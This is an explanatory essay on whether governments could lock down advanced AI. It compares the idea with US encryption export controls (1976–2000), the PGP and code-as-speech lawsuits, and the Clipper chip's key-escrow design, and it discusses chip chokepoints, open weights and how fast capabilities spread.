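# Can Governments Keep Advanced AI Locked Down? A Comparison with the Crypto Wars and Other Technology Controls

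## What a lockdown of AI would mean, and why people disagree about it

Advanced artificial intelligence can do things that governments believe only they should do, such as breaking into computer networks, and the United States government has begun to limit who may have it. A lockdown of AI would go further, giving governments lasting control over who may build, hold or use the most capable systems. People who disagree about whether this could work mostly base their arguments on what happened to earlier technologies.

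One view is that technology always escapes control. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the past thousand years for *The Futility of Prohibition*, an essay on his blog The Technium, and found about 40. A few lasted for centuries, such as shogunate Japan's ban on guns, but most were short, and technologies banned in one country kept thriving in another. "Prohibitions are in effect postponements," he concluded. His chart of how long bans last leaves out those still in force, which biases the result towards short bans. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make a narrower case about AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but that AI has no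 such physical bottleneck, its core techniques are common knowledge, and rival states can match the best systems within months.

The opposite view is that AI depends on too much heavy, expensive and visible equipment to escape government control. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht points out that states have absorbed one powerful technology after another, from tanks to supercomputers, and he treats their defeat over encryption in the 1990s as an exception. He argues that AI needs centralised infrastructure and enormous investment, and survives largely because the government tolerates it. He expects a lockdown, though he dislikes the prospect, and thinks it could be stable once in place because AI could help to enforce it. Despite their different conclusions, he and the two Princeton authors all expect that, if nobody intervenes, the dangerous abilities of today's best systems will turn up in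 models that anyone can download. They disagree about whether a government can prevent that, and about how much harm the attempt would do.

### How a frontier model is made and used

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and making one starts with chips. A few companies, of which Nvidia is the best known, design processors for the vast amount of parallel arithmetic that AI requires. TSMC makes nearly all the leading-edge ones, mostly in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch firm that is the only maker of the machines that etch the finest patterns onto silicon. Three companies make most of the high-speed memory that goes into each chip. These stages of production are chokepoints, meaning they have so few participants that whoever controls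 them can control the whole supply chain.

Developers train a model in data centres on thousands of these chips, each of which draws about as much electricity as a microwave oven running nonstop. During this training run, the model processes an enormous quantity of data, and software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called model weights, to improve its predictions. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power (usually shortened to "compute") can run the model.

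Running a model takes chips too. One answer needs far less compute than a training run, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judge that most AI compute already goes to answering users, because there are so many of them. A thief who steals the weights therefore has a working model but still lacks the chips to serve it to millions of people.

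A developer can let others use its model by hosting it or by publishing its weights. With a hosted model, users send questions over the internet and the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the company can refuse a request, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, alter and run the weights. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) stress in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that publishing the weights cannot be undone. A competitor can still copy some of a hosted model's abilities without access to its weights, by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them, a technique called distillation.

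### What the state would control, and against whom

A government that wanted to lock down AI could try to control knowledge (the methods, code and research papers), copies of the finished product (the weights), or the means of production (the chips, the data centres and the machines that make chips). Sastry and colleagues note that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and that one person's use of them takes nothing away from anyone else's. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, so only one party can hold a given chip at a time, inspectors can count them, and sellers can refuse to supply them.

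The claim that AI has no physical bottleneck is right about existing models, which spread like any other file. It is much less convincing about building the next frontier model, because that takes tens of thousands of chips that pass through one company's factories.

What a lockdown requires also depends on who is to be kept out. To exclude a rival state, a government watches its borders, its exporters and foreign spies. It has to license an industry at home if it wants to exclude all but a few chosen companies. Excluding the public is the most demanding, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect that a serious attempt would need government approval of model releases, restrictions on open weights and even limits on access to hosted models. A country can do one of these without the others. When the United States barred sales of the most powerful AI chips to Chinese organisations in October 2022, American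 firms could still buy as many as they could get, and the rule made exceptions for the chips in consumer devices.

### Holding a lead and denying a capability

Two governments could impose the same restriction for different purposes. Fixed-capability control aims to keep a given level of ability out of others' hands permanently. Lead control aims to keep others a certain distance behind the frontier, whatever level they reach. AI policy researcher Helen Toner draws much the same distinction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, between "fixed-capability targets" and "frontier targets". She thinks terrorism calls for fixed-capability control, which is also the kind that AI makes hardest. Someone who wants help engineering smallpox in a garage needs only a good enough model, not the best in the world.

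Pilz and colleagues show why the two aims come apart. In their model, *i* is the money a developer spends on compute for training. A function *f*ₕ, which stands for the price performance of chips, turns the money into a number of arithmetic operations. A second function *f*ₐ, which stands for the quality of the algorithms, turns the operations into performance *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Chips and algorithms improve over time, so each year the same money buys a better model (the performance effect) and the same model costs less (the access effect). Suppose a leader spends a billion dollars and a follower spends ten million. If both can buy the same chips and use the same methods, the leader stays ahead every year. But matching the model the leader built this year keeps getting cheaper, and if progress continues, the follower will eventually be able to do it for ten million dollars.

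Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that pace, a result that needed 36,000 chips would need 6,000 a year later and 1,000 a year after that, even if the chips did not improve. The price of using models is falling too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that it falls by a factor of five to ten each year for a given level of performance on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability.

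Toner asks readers to imagine the same thing happening with nuclear weapons, so that a small bomb required less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few large plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

Pilz and colleagues point out, however, that followers catch up with the leader where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from having the best one.

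American policy towards China has drawn on both aims. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, a speech to a technology summit in September 2022, Sullivan described the old approach as a sliding scale on which the country needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". For technologies such as advanced chips, he wanted "as large of a lead as possible". The chip controls followed less than a month later. According to *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, their purpose was to freeze China's advanced chip production and supercomputing. If such a freeze held, China would stay at a fixed level and the American lead would grow for as long as American technology kept advancing.

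By Epoch AI's index of capabilities, every frontier model from 2023 to early 2026 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. That is a modest success for lead control, though the chip rules may deserve only part of the credit. But the policy failed to keep any particular capability from China, since Chinese developers reached each American level four to 14 months later.

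Even the modest success depends on how the gap is measured. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the gap between the US and China had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The two measures give different results for the lead, but neither gives reason to think that a fixed capability could be kept out of China.

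Keeping a capability from the public has worked no better. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models of six to 12 months earlier. It added that small models are more likely to be tuned to benchmark tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

A control that is bound to fail in the end may still be worth having. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its general spread an "adaptation buffer", in which power companies can repair their networks and health authorities can stockpile protective equipment. On this view, a control can reasonably be expected to delay the spread by a year or two, but not to prevent it permanently. Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed to track chips and guard model weights to keep dangerous models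 from terrorists indefinitely. She concedes that if AI advances fast enough, the buffer may be too short to be of much use. Kapoor and Narayanan, who also want the effort to go into defences, think restrictions can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most.

### How an export licence works

Many attempts to control technology rely on export controls, which require a seller to obtain a licence before sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs the system for commercial products that also have military uses. An exporter first checks whether the product is on the control list, and then whether the destination, buyer and likely use trigger a licence requirement. If they do, the exporter applies for a licence, and officials approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse.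 The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without publishing a rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter.

The legal meaning of "export" is wider than the everyday one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation *§ 734.13 Export* (2025) covers sending an item out of the country in any manner, including sending a file over the internet. It also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law calls a deemed export. An American company can therefore need a licence to explain a design to a foreign engineer it employs in California. The University of Pittsburgh's guidance for researchers, *Export (EAR 734.2(b)(1) and ITAR 120.17)*, says that a foreign person in the country may operate controlled equipment without a licence but may need one to receive the technology or source code behind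 it.

The government deliberately left large gaps in the deemed-export rule. The rule exempts permanent residents and refugees, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* explains. It also exempts research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish and work that uses only public information. Because a great deal of AI research appears in open papers, licensing can restrict hardware and unpublished code much more effectively than ideas.

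### Five questions for every case

Encryption software, uranium centrifuges and language models are very different technologies, but we can compare attempts to control them by asking five questions.

1. Can people copy the controlled thing cheaply?
2. How many suppliers are there, and how visible are they?
3. Do substitutes exist outside the government's reach?
4. Who at home loses from the control?
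5. How long did it hold, and what did that time buy?

Model weights can be copied like any file, but advanced chips are very hard to copy. The visibility of suppliers matters as well as their number, because a government cannot license a firm it cannot find. A laptop running a downloaded model is much easier to hide than a data centre with thousands of chips, which could be noticed from its electricity use alone.

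Substitutes can exist before a control is imposed, or the control can lead to their development. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, lost access to TSMC under American rules and now has its AI chips made through a separate chain of suppliers. By Epoch AI's count, Huawei's chips were about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025. Whether the rules hastened this shift is disputed, because China was working towards its own chip industry long before 2022.

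People and companies at home who lose out from controls matter because they vote, lobby and sue. Chip makers were among the sharpest critics of the 2022 rules. Leicht expects less resistance from the companies that build frontier models, which he thinks will accept a good deal of government control to stay in the race. If he is right, AI lacks an opponent of controls like the American software industry, which helped to undo the controls on encryption exports.

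How long a control lasts is easy to measure but can be a misleading guide to whether it worked. Kelly counted how long bans lasted and admitted that it is much harder to tell whether they worked in the meantime. A 20-year control may have stopped nobody if buyers could get the same thing elsewhere all along, while a 12-month control may have given every bank in a country time to fix its software.

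## Encryption export controls in the United States, 1976–2000

The encryption fight of the 1990s, Leicht's exception, is probably the best-known case of a government failing to hold back a technology. The United States spent most of that decade trying to stop its own companies from selling strong encryption abroad, and in January 2000 it mostly gave up. By then the controls were about 50 years old, and what they achieved in that time is much harder to establish than how they ended.

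### Keys, and how long it takes to guess one

Encryption scrambles a message with a mathematical procedure, called an algorithm, and a secret number, called a key. Someone who intercepts the scrambled text and knows the algorithm can still try every possible key until one of them produces something readable. How long that takes depends on the length of the key. A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* ones and zeros, which makes 2ⁿ possible keys, so each extra bit doubles the work. A machine that tests *r* keys a second needs a time *T* to try all of them:

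*T* = 2ⁿ / *r*

On average it will hit the right key about halfway through. (All this assumes a well-designed algorithm. A bad one may have shortcuts that make the length of the key irrelevant.)

Until the 1970s, the sender and receiver of an encrypted message needed the same key and had to exchange it beforehand by courier or some other safe route. Armies and embassies could afford couriers, but a shop and a customer who had never met could not. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published a method that removed the need for a safe route. Two people openly agree on a prime number *p* and a smaller number *g*. One picks a secret number *a*, raises *g* to the power *a*, divides by *p* and sends the remainder. The other does the same with a secret number *b*. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, divides by *p* and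 takes the remainder. Both get the same result, which they use as their key.

With *p* = 23, *g* = 5 and the secrets 4 and 3, the two messages are 4 and 10, and both people end up with 18. An eavesdropper could quickly work out the secrets from numbers this small, but nobody knew a practical way to do it when *p* had hundreds of digits. This family of methods, called public-key cryptography, let strangers communicate securely over an open network.

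Before the academics Diffie and Hellman openly published their paper in 1976, the National Security Agency (NSA) had a near monopoly on cryptography, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own. In 1977 the government published a good algorithm, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), to protect unclassified data. Its key was 56 bits long, down from 128 in IBM's original design, which made critics suspect the NSA of weakening it. The NSA also tried to restrain academic research, with little success.

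### Software as a munition

The government could still control products. After the Second World War almost the only buyers of serious encryption were armed forces and governments, so the United States put all of it on the Munitions List, the State Department's register of military goods. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that every sale needed its own licence, which named the product and the final customer. (Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from looser rules.) Licensing each sale was workable for a cipher machine sold to an allied army, but not for software that passed through several resellers to buyers the manufacturer would never meet.

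The Commerce Department's rules for goods with both civilian and military uses were less strict than the State Department's. According to the National Research Council, Commerce officials had 120 days to decide, had to consider whether foreign firms already sold something equivalent, and might have to defend a refusal in court. The State Department had no deadline and could ignore foreign supply, and its decisions were not subject to court review. Much of the argument in the 1990s was therefore about which department should control encryption exports.

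The government made exceptions for banks, which could buy encryption of any strength for moving money, and for the foreign branches of American companies, which usually got licences for encryption stronger than the ordinary limit. In 1992, the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, made a deal that covered everyone else. Mass-market programs that used either of two RSA algorithms could be exported under less strict rules if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. The numbers they used to exchange keys by public-key methods could be no longer than 512 bits, a limit that caused trouble more than 20 years later. The National Research Council committee looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and found none, and the figure was most likely a political compromise.

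Americans could legally use any encryption they liked at home, but the export rules still affected what they used. Diffie and Landau write that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and that two versions of a product cost more to make, sell and support than one. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a boxed version in the United States with 128-bit keys, but limited its free download to 40 bits because people abroad could download it too. Most Americans chose the free version. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows worldwide with a 40-bit module that users could replace, though many never would. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a briefing for Congress, describes the Clinton administration as deliberately using export controls to influence what Americans could buy at home.

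### PGP and the printed book

Meanwhile, encryption was also spreading without companies selling it. In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer unknown among cryptographers, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It came with its source code (the human-readable text of the program), and its keys were far longer than the export rules permitted. Users soon copied it abroad over the internet. In 1993 federal investigators began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, and a grand jury in San Jose took up the case. The government dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges or giving a reason.

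Diffie and Landau suspect that this was partly because MIT Press had published the whole source code of PGP as a book, in a typeface chosen for easy scanning. The government did not try to stop the book, presumably because it expected to lose. A foreigner who bought a copy could scan the pages and have a working program, and volunteers in Europe did this with a later version in 1997.

Officials let printed code leave the country freely but required a licence for the same code on a floppy disk. Philip Karn, an engineer, tested this rule in 1994 by asking the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with code printed in it. The department answered that the book was in the public domain and outside its control. Karn then submitted a disk of source code from the book, and in June 1995 the department confirmed on appeal that the disk was a "defense article" on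 the Munitions List.

President Clinton moved export licensing for most encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department in November 1996, but the change gave industry less than it had wanted. Some of the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce too. Encryption also lost the usual exemptions for software that was publicly available or that foreigners already sold, and posting an encryption program on the internet now counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from getting it.

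The administration offered to let companies export 56-bit DES products for the next two years if they promised to develop systems for recovering users' keys. It had already pushed this idea without success in the Clipper chip of 1993. In September 1998, before the two years were up, the government dropped the condition for most 56-bit products, but by then customers around the world wanted 128 bits.

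### What 90 billion keys a second does to a limit

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, showed how weak DES's 56-bit keys were. RSA had been running public contests with prizes for finding the key to a message encrypted with DES. Thousands of volunteers with networked computers had won the first two. For the third, the EFF and its partners built a machine from custom chips that only tested DES keys. According to the EFF, the machine took less than a year to build, cost under $250,000, and tested more than 88 billion keys a second. Rambus, a chip company that later bought one of the firms behind the design, puts the speed at more than 92 billion, from over 37,000 search units running at once. The calculations below use 90 billion.

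| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

The machine found the key in 56 hours, which was somewhat lucky because it had searched only about a quarter of the possibilities. The decrypted message read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys". In January 1999 the same machine, together with nearly 100,000 ordinary computers on the internet, cracked another DES message in 22 hours and 15 minutes. The EFF (1999) announced that they were testing a combined 245 billion keys a second when they found the key. Searching every DES key at that rate would take three and a half days.

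People had known for some time that 40-bit keys were too short to be secure. In 1992 a personal computer could break a message encrypted with one in about a month. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke one in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1996 an MIT student also did it in eight days, using a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested 830,000 keys a second.

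The student's computer would have needed about 2,700 years to search every 56-bit key. By that measure DES looked safe, and the National Research Council committee judged in 1996 that it would probably be "good enough" for another decade against all but the best-funded attackers. The EFF's machine, which followed two years later, tested roughly 36,000 times as many keys per second per dollar as the student's computer. The comparison is rough, since the two attacked different algorithms, but most of the gain must have come from the custom chips, because ordinary computers did not improve nearly that much in two years.

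A longer key adds almost nothing to the defender's costs, but each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. If search speed doubles every 18 months, as the committee assumed, an attacker needs 24 years to make up the 16 bits between a 40-bit key and a 56-bit key, and 108 years to make up the 72 bits between 56 and 128. Customers could get the longer key for about the same price, so they understandably stopped wanting the shorter one.

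Even 40-bit encryption could still hinder mass surveillance. A machine testing 90 billion keys a second takes an average of six seconds to find a key, so it can decrypt about 14,000 messages a day. That is enough to spy on one company, but an agency that listens to much of the world's traffic has to decide within a fraction of a second whether a message is worth recording. Diffie and Landau point out that even weak encryption would have been a formidable barrier to this kind of listening if a few per cent of the world's messages had used it. The 40-bit limit therefore gave customers too little protection and is unlikely to have pleased the NSA either.

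### The studies that officials did not want to hear

Congress had asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the national academies, to examine US encryption policy as a whole. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances, and so many were former officials that critics of the policy expected the committee to defend it. After 18 months of work, the committee reported in the summer of 1996 that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages.

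The National Research Council committee believed that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government see and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials already accepted that they would be able to read less in the long run. The committee thought the controls had succeeded to some extent in delaying the spread, with a "nontrivial" effect on the use of encryption around the world. American products made up a large share of world sales, and very few foreign firms offered encryption built into ordinary software such as word processors or browsers. Anyone could download a separate encryption program, but few companies wanted to rely on unsupported software from the internet.

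The committee could not say how much of the delay was due to the controls, because encryption was not widely used even inside the United States, where anyone could have it. It also said that export rules for American software made no difference to the major powers, which built their own ciphers.

The National Research Council advised relaxing the controls without abolishing them. It said that companies should be able to export 56-bit DES easily, that the limit should rise as computers improved, and that the remaining controls would "buy time" for the security agencies to adjust. It also warned that controls could slow the spread of products but not contain knowledge, and that an overly strict policy would create foreign competitors. The advice had no visible effect on policy at first.

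In June 1999, a team led from George Washington University reported 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997 (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*). *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) gives the same figures for the 1999 survey. At least 167 of the 805 products used algorithms stronger than DES. The team judged that foreign products were, on average, about as good as American ones.

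This deserves some suspicion. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the research. The survey also counted products and not sales, so a program with a dozen users counted as much as one with a million. It built on an older database whose compilers, by the mid-1990s, had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products they listed. When the National Research Council committee read the brochures of some of those products, it found bad mistakes. One British program accepted a key a single character long. (The committee did not think that American products were necessarily better.)

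The German company Brokat is a better sign of what the controls cost American firms. Hoffman and colleagues describe it by quoting a 1998 report from a government advisory committee. German banks wanted stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and Brokat sold it to them. Within about four years, it had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the controls had cost American firms a market in banking software worth much more than the encryption inside it.

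### Three lawsuits over code as speech

Three Americans went to court to argue that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. One of them, Karn, lost the first round in March 1996, when Judge Richey (1996) ruled for the government in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. Richey was willing to assume that the code on Karn's disk was speech, but he held that the restriction was lawful because it targeted what the code could do on a computer, not the ideas in it. Karn appealed. Responsibility for encryption exports then moved to the Commerce Department, and the appeals court sent the case back so that the lower court could consider the new rules.

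As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which reduce a text of any length to a short fingerprint. Partly to show that the distinction was absurd, he wrote Snuffle, a program of less than four printed pages that turned any suitable hash function into an encryption system. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the program, a set of instructions in English, or even the academic paper that described the idea. It withdrew the claim about the paper after he sued in 1995.

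A federal district court sided with Bernstein, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The rules required a licence before publication, which American courts call a prior restraint and view with great suspicion. Such a system is lawful only with strict safeguards, and this one had hardly any. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or pass it to the president, who had no deadline, and a rejected applicant could not challenge the decision in court.

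Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow and that much software is not expressive. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought even this holding went too far. He argued that code was closer to conduct than to speech, since most people who export encryption code have no interest in discussing it and only want to use it to keep information secret. He thought Bernstein could at most challenge how the rules applied to his own academic work.

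The decision stood for less than five months. On 30 September 1999 Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government rewrote its rules first. Bernstein challenged the new rules too. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer said the government would not enforce several parts of them, as Bernstein (2003) reported in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*. The judge dismissed the case the following year because Bernstein could no longer show that the rules threatened him.

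The third plaintiff, Peter Junger, taught law in Ohio and wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. Commerce officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but that an electronic version of the book would need one if it contained controlled code. The district court decided that encryption code was too functional to count as speech. In 2000 another appeal court, the Sixth Circuit, reversed that decision. Chief Judge Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protected source code, though national security could still outweigh that protection. The court did not decide whether it did in this case, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider under the new rules.

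None of the three cases reached the Supreme Court. Camp's *Code as Speech* compares where they stood after the appeals. The 1996 transfer sent Karn back to the district court, and the 2000 rewriting of the rules did the same to Junger and ended Bernstein's rehearing. Diffie and Landau think the government was delighted to avoid a ruling, since the Supreme Court might have struck down the controls on source code. The Sixth Circuit's decision that code is protected speech survives, but the courts have not settled when a government may require a licence to publish it.

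### Why the government gave in

On 16 September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would lift most of the controls, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Key length now had little effect on whether a product could be exported. A company could export any "retail" product, roughly one that it sold widely and did not tailor to each customer, after a single review that officials were supposed to finish within 30 days. Anyone could post free source code on the internet if they told the government. Some controls remained, chiefly on sales to foreign governments and on equipment that protects whole communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets. When the European Union freed encryption trade among its members and close partners in June 2000, the United States followed within weeks.

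The ease of copying software made the export controls look foolish, but it does not explain when the government relaxed them. PGP had spread around the world by the early 1990s, and the policy lasted for most of another decade. Free software became more of a threat to the controls when businesses started to rely on it in the mid-1990s, because foreign programmers could add strong encryption to an American program once they had its source code, and officials had no single manufacturer to pressure.

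For most of the period, foreign supply of encryption was more a worry than a reality. The administration even tried to limit it through diplomacy. In December 1998 it persuaded 33 countries to agree to leave mass-market products of up to 64 bits uncontrolled, which implied that they would control anything stronger. The following April, a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led network for intercepting communications, and many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying on their companies. European governments lost whatever interest they had in helping to keep encryption weak.

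Commerce and politics are the most likely reasons the government loosened the export rules. The internet created a large market for secure transactions and an industry that lost money every month under the rules. From 1996, members of Congress introduced bills to loosen them. None was close to the majority needed to override a presidential veto, but in 1999 one passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was heading for a vote when Gore made his announcement. Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. Diffie and Landau observe that by acting first, the administration kept control over the details, which it would have lost under a new law.

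The courts probably helped too. The announcement came four months after the Bernstein decision, and its special treatment of published source code addressed the kind of case the government was losing. Resistance inside the government had also weakened. Officials had publicly defended the controls by talking about terrorists and drug dealers, and their proposals had shifted towards the needs of the police, so the intelligence agencies had less reason to fight for them. The armed forces wanted to buy cheap commercial software with decent security.

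The government did not reverse the decision after the attacks of September 2001. Within weeks of the attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but he found no support from the Bush administration or other members of Congress and dropped the idea. The Commerce Department still defended the remaining controls that year, on the grounds that criminals, terrorists and hostile states could use encryption.

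### Did the controls fail?

The controls did not keep strong encryption from foreigners permanently, but officials told the National Research Council that they wanted delay. By that standard, Diffie and Landau, who were critics of the policy, judge that it worked for 40 of its 50 years. The last years are harder to judge. About 23 years passed between Diffie and Hellman's paper and the rules of January 2000, but for much of that time few people outside banks and governments wanted encryption, so there was little for the controls to delay. Between the first commercial web browsers in late 1994 and early 2000, millions of people would have had strong encryption if the rules had allowed it. The controls therefore delayed strong encryption by about five years in products that people used without thinking about encryption.

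The controls may account for less than those five years of delay. After the rules had changed, Diffie and Landau wrote that encryption still protected only a minuscule fraction of the world's communications. They blamed this partly on the difficulty of building it into existing systems and on a weak market. If use remained low once the controls had gone, the controls cannot have been the only thing that kept it low before. Only people with access to the NSA's secrets could say what the delay was worth to the agency.

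The controls lasted as long as they did because a few American companies made the software that most of the world's computers ran. These companies were visible, had a lot to lose and obeyed the law. Individuals who cared about secrecy could get PGP, but everyone else used whatever came with the computer, which the government could influence through these companies.

The 40-bit limit was also a fixed-capability control, and falling computing costs undermined it by making the permitted encryption so easy to break that it became worthless. Customers then had no reason to accept it. This differs from the worry about AI, which is that forbidden abilities will become cheap, because strong encryption was nearly free from the start.

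Weak "export-grade" encryption remained in use after the rules that had created it were gone. Many web servers and browsers still supported it long after 2000 so that they could work with old software. Browsers and servers agree on an encryption method at the start of each connection, and in March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw in this process, named FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website then replied with a 512-bit public key, the old legal maximum, and a bug in several popular browsers, including Apple's Safari, made them accept it. The attacker could break the key within hours on about $100 of rented computers, then read or change the traffic for as long as the website kept using that key. More than a third of the web servers that browsers trusted were vulnerable when the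 researchers first scanned them.

Two months later another team announced Logjam, a similar attack on the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had invented. This time the flaw was in the protocol's design, so even a browser without bugs was at risk. About 8% of the million most popular websites still accepted 512-bit primes, and most of those used the same prime. After a week of computation on that prime, the team could break an individual connection in about a minute.

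Both flaws exposed Americans as well as foreigners, 15 years after the government had abandoned the policy that led to them. The NSA's website was among those vulnerable to FREAK. Nobody knows how much harm either flaw did before it was discovered.

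## Government access built into encryption products: the Clipper chip and Crypto AG

Export limits make a product weak against every attacker, but governments have also tried to make products that only they can break. Because this kind of control is built into the product, it also reaches customers at home, and some people now propose something similar for AI chips. The United States tried it openly for encryption in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which failed within a few years. It had secretly been doing much the same since 1970 through Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments, in an operation that lasted for decades.

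### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES, the government's 56-bit standard. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative that would let police decrypt calls, and AT&T agreed to switch, as Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). The White House announced the new device, the Clipper chip, on 16 April 1993. Its approach is known as key escrow because someone keeps a copy of each key for the government's use.

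The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a classified cipher designed by the NSA. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, 24 bits longer than those of DES. At the government's request, a panel of outside experts examined the cipher and found no significant risk that it could be broken by a method faster than trying every key. They estimated that in 36 years, trying every Skipjack key would cost as much as trying every DES key did at the time.

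Eavesdroppers therefore had little hope of breaking into a call, but the police could get in by another route:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent secret key, called the unit key. The government kept a copy of the unit key in two parts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards, held one part and the Treasury Department held the other.
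2. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a new session key, which Skipjack used to encrypt the conversation.
3. Each chip also sent a Law Enforcement Access Field. This held the chip's serial number and a copy of the session key, locked with the unit key. Another key, shared by all the chips, encrypted the whole field.
4. Officers with legal authority recorded the call and the field, removed the outer layer of encryption and read the serial number.
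5. They gave the serial number to NIST and the Treasury, which each released their part of the unit key.
6. The officers combined the parts, used the unit key to unlock the session key, and used the session key to decrypt the call.

Splitting the unit key protected it from a dishonest official at either agency. If *A* and *B* are the two parts, the unit key *U* is

*U* = *A* ⊕ *B*

where ⊕ means comparing two strings of bits and writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. If *A* begins 0110 and *B* begins 1101, then *U* begins 1011. Someone who has only *A* learns nothing, because every possible *U* is still equally likely. The split did not restrain officers who had both parts, though. The unit key could unlock every call from that device, including calls made after the legal authority had run out, so other safeguards had to prevent this.

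### Why hardly anyone wanted it

Using Clipper was voluntary, but the administration hoped to create a market for it by buying many of the devices itself and letting companies export them freely, which it did not allow for other strong encryption.

Only two of the 320 comments that NIST received on the plan were positive, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from a think tank that favours strong encryption. Apple, IBM and 24 other large computer companies criticised the plan's economics. The government adopted the technology as a federal standard in February 1994 anyway, and a poll the next month found that 80% of Americans opposed it.

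Clipper's secret cipher, Skipjack, was one problem. Cryptographers trust a published cipher once many people have tried and failed to break it, but almost nobody outside the NSA could examine Skipjack. To keep it secret, the government allowed it only in tamper-resistant hardware, which customers had to buy from a single supplier. AT&T's device cost more than $1,000, when software could encrypt for almost nothing. Diffie also objected that Clipper again required people to trust a third party with their keys, which public-key cryptography had made unnecessary.

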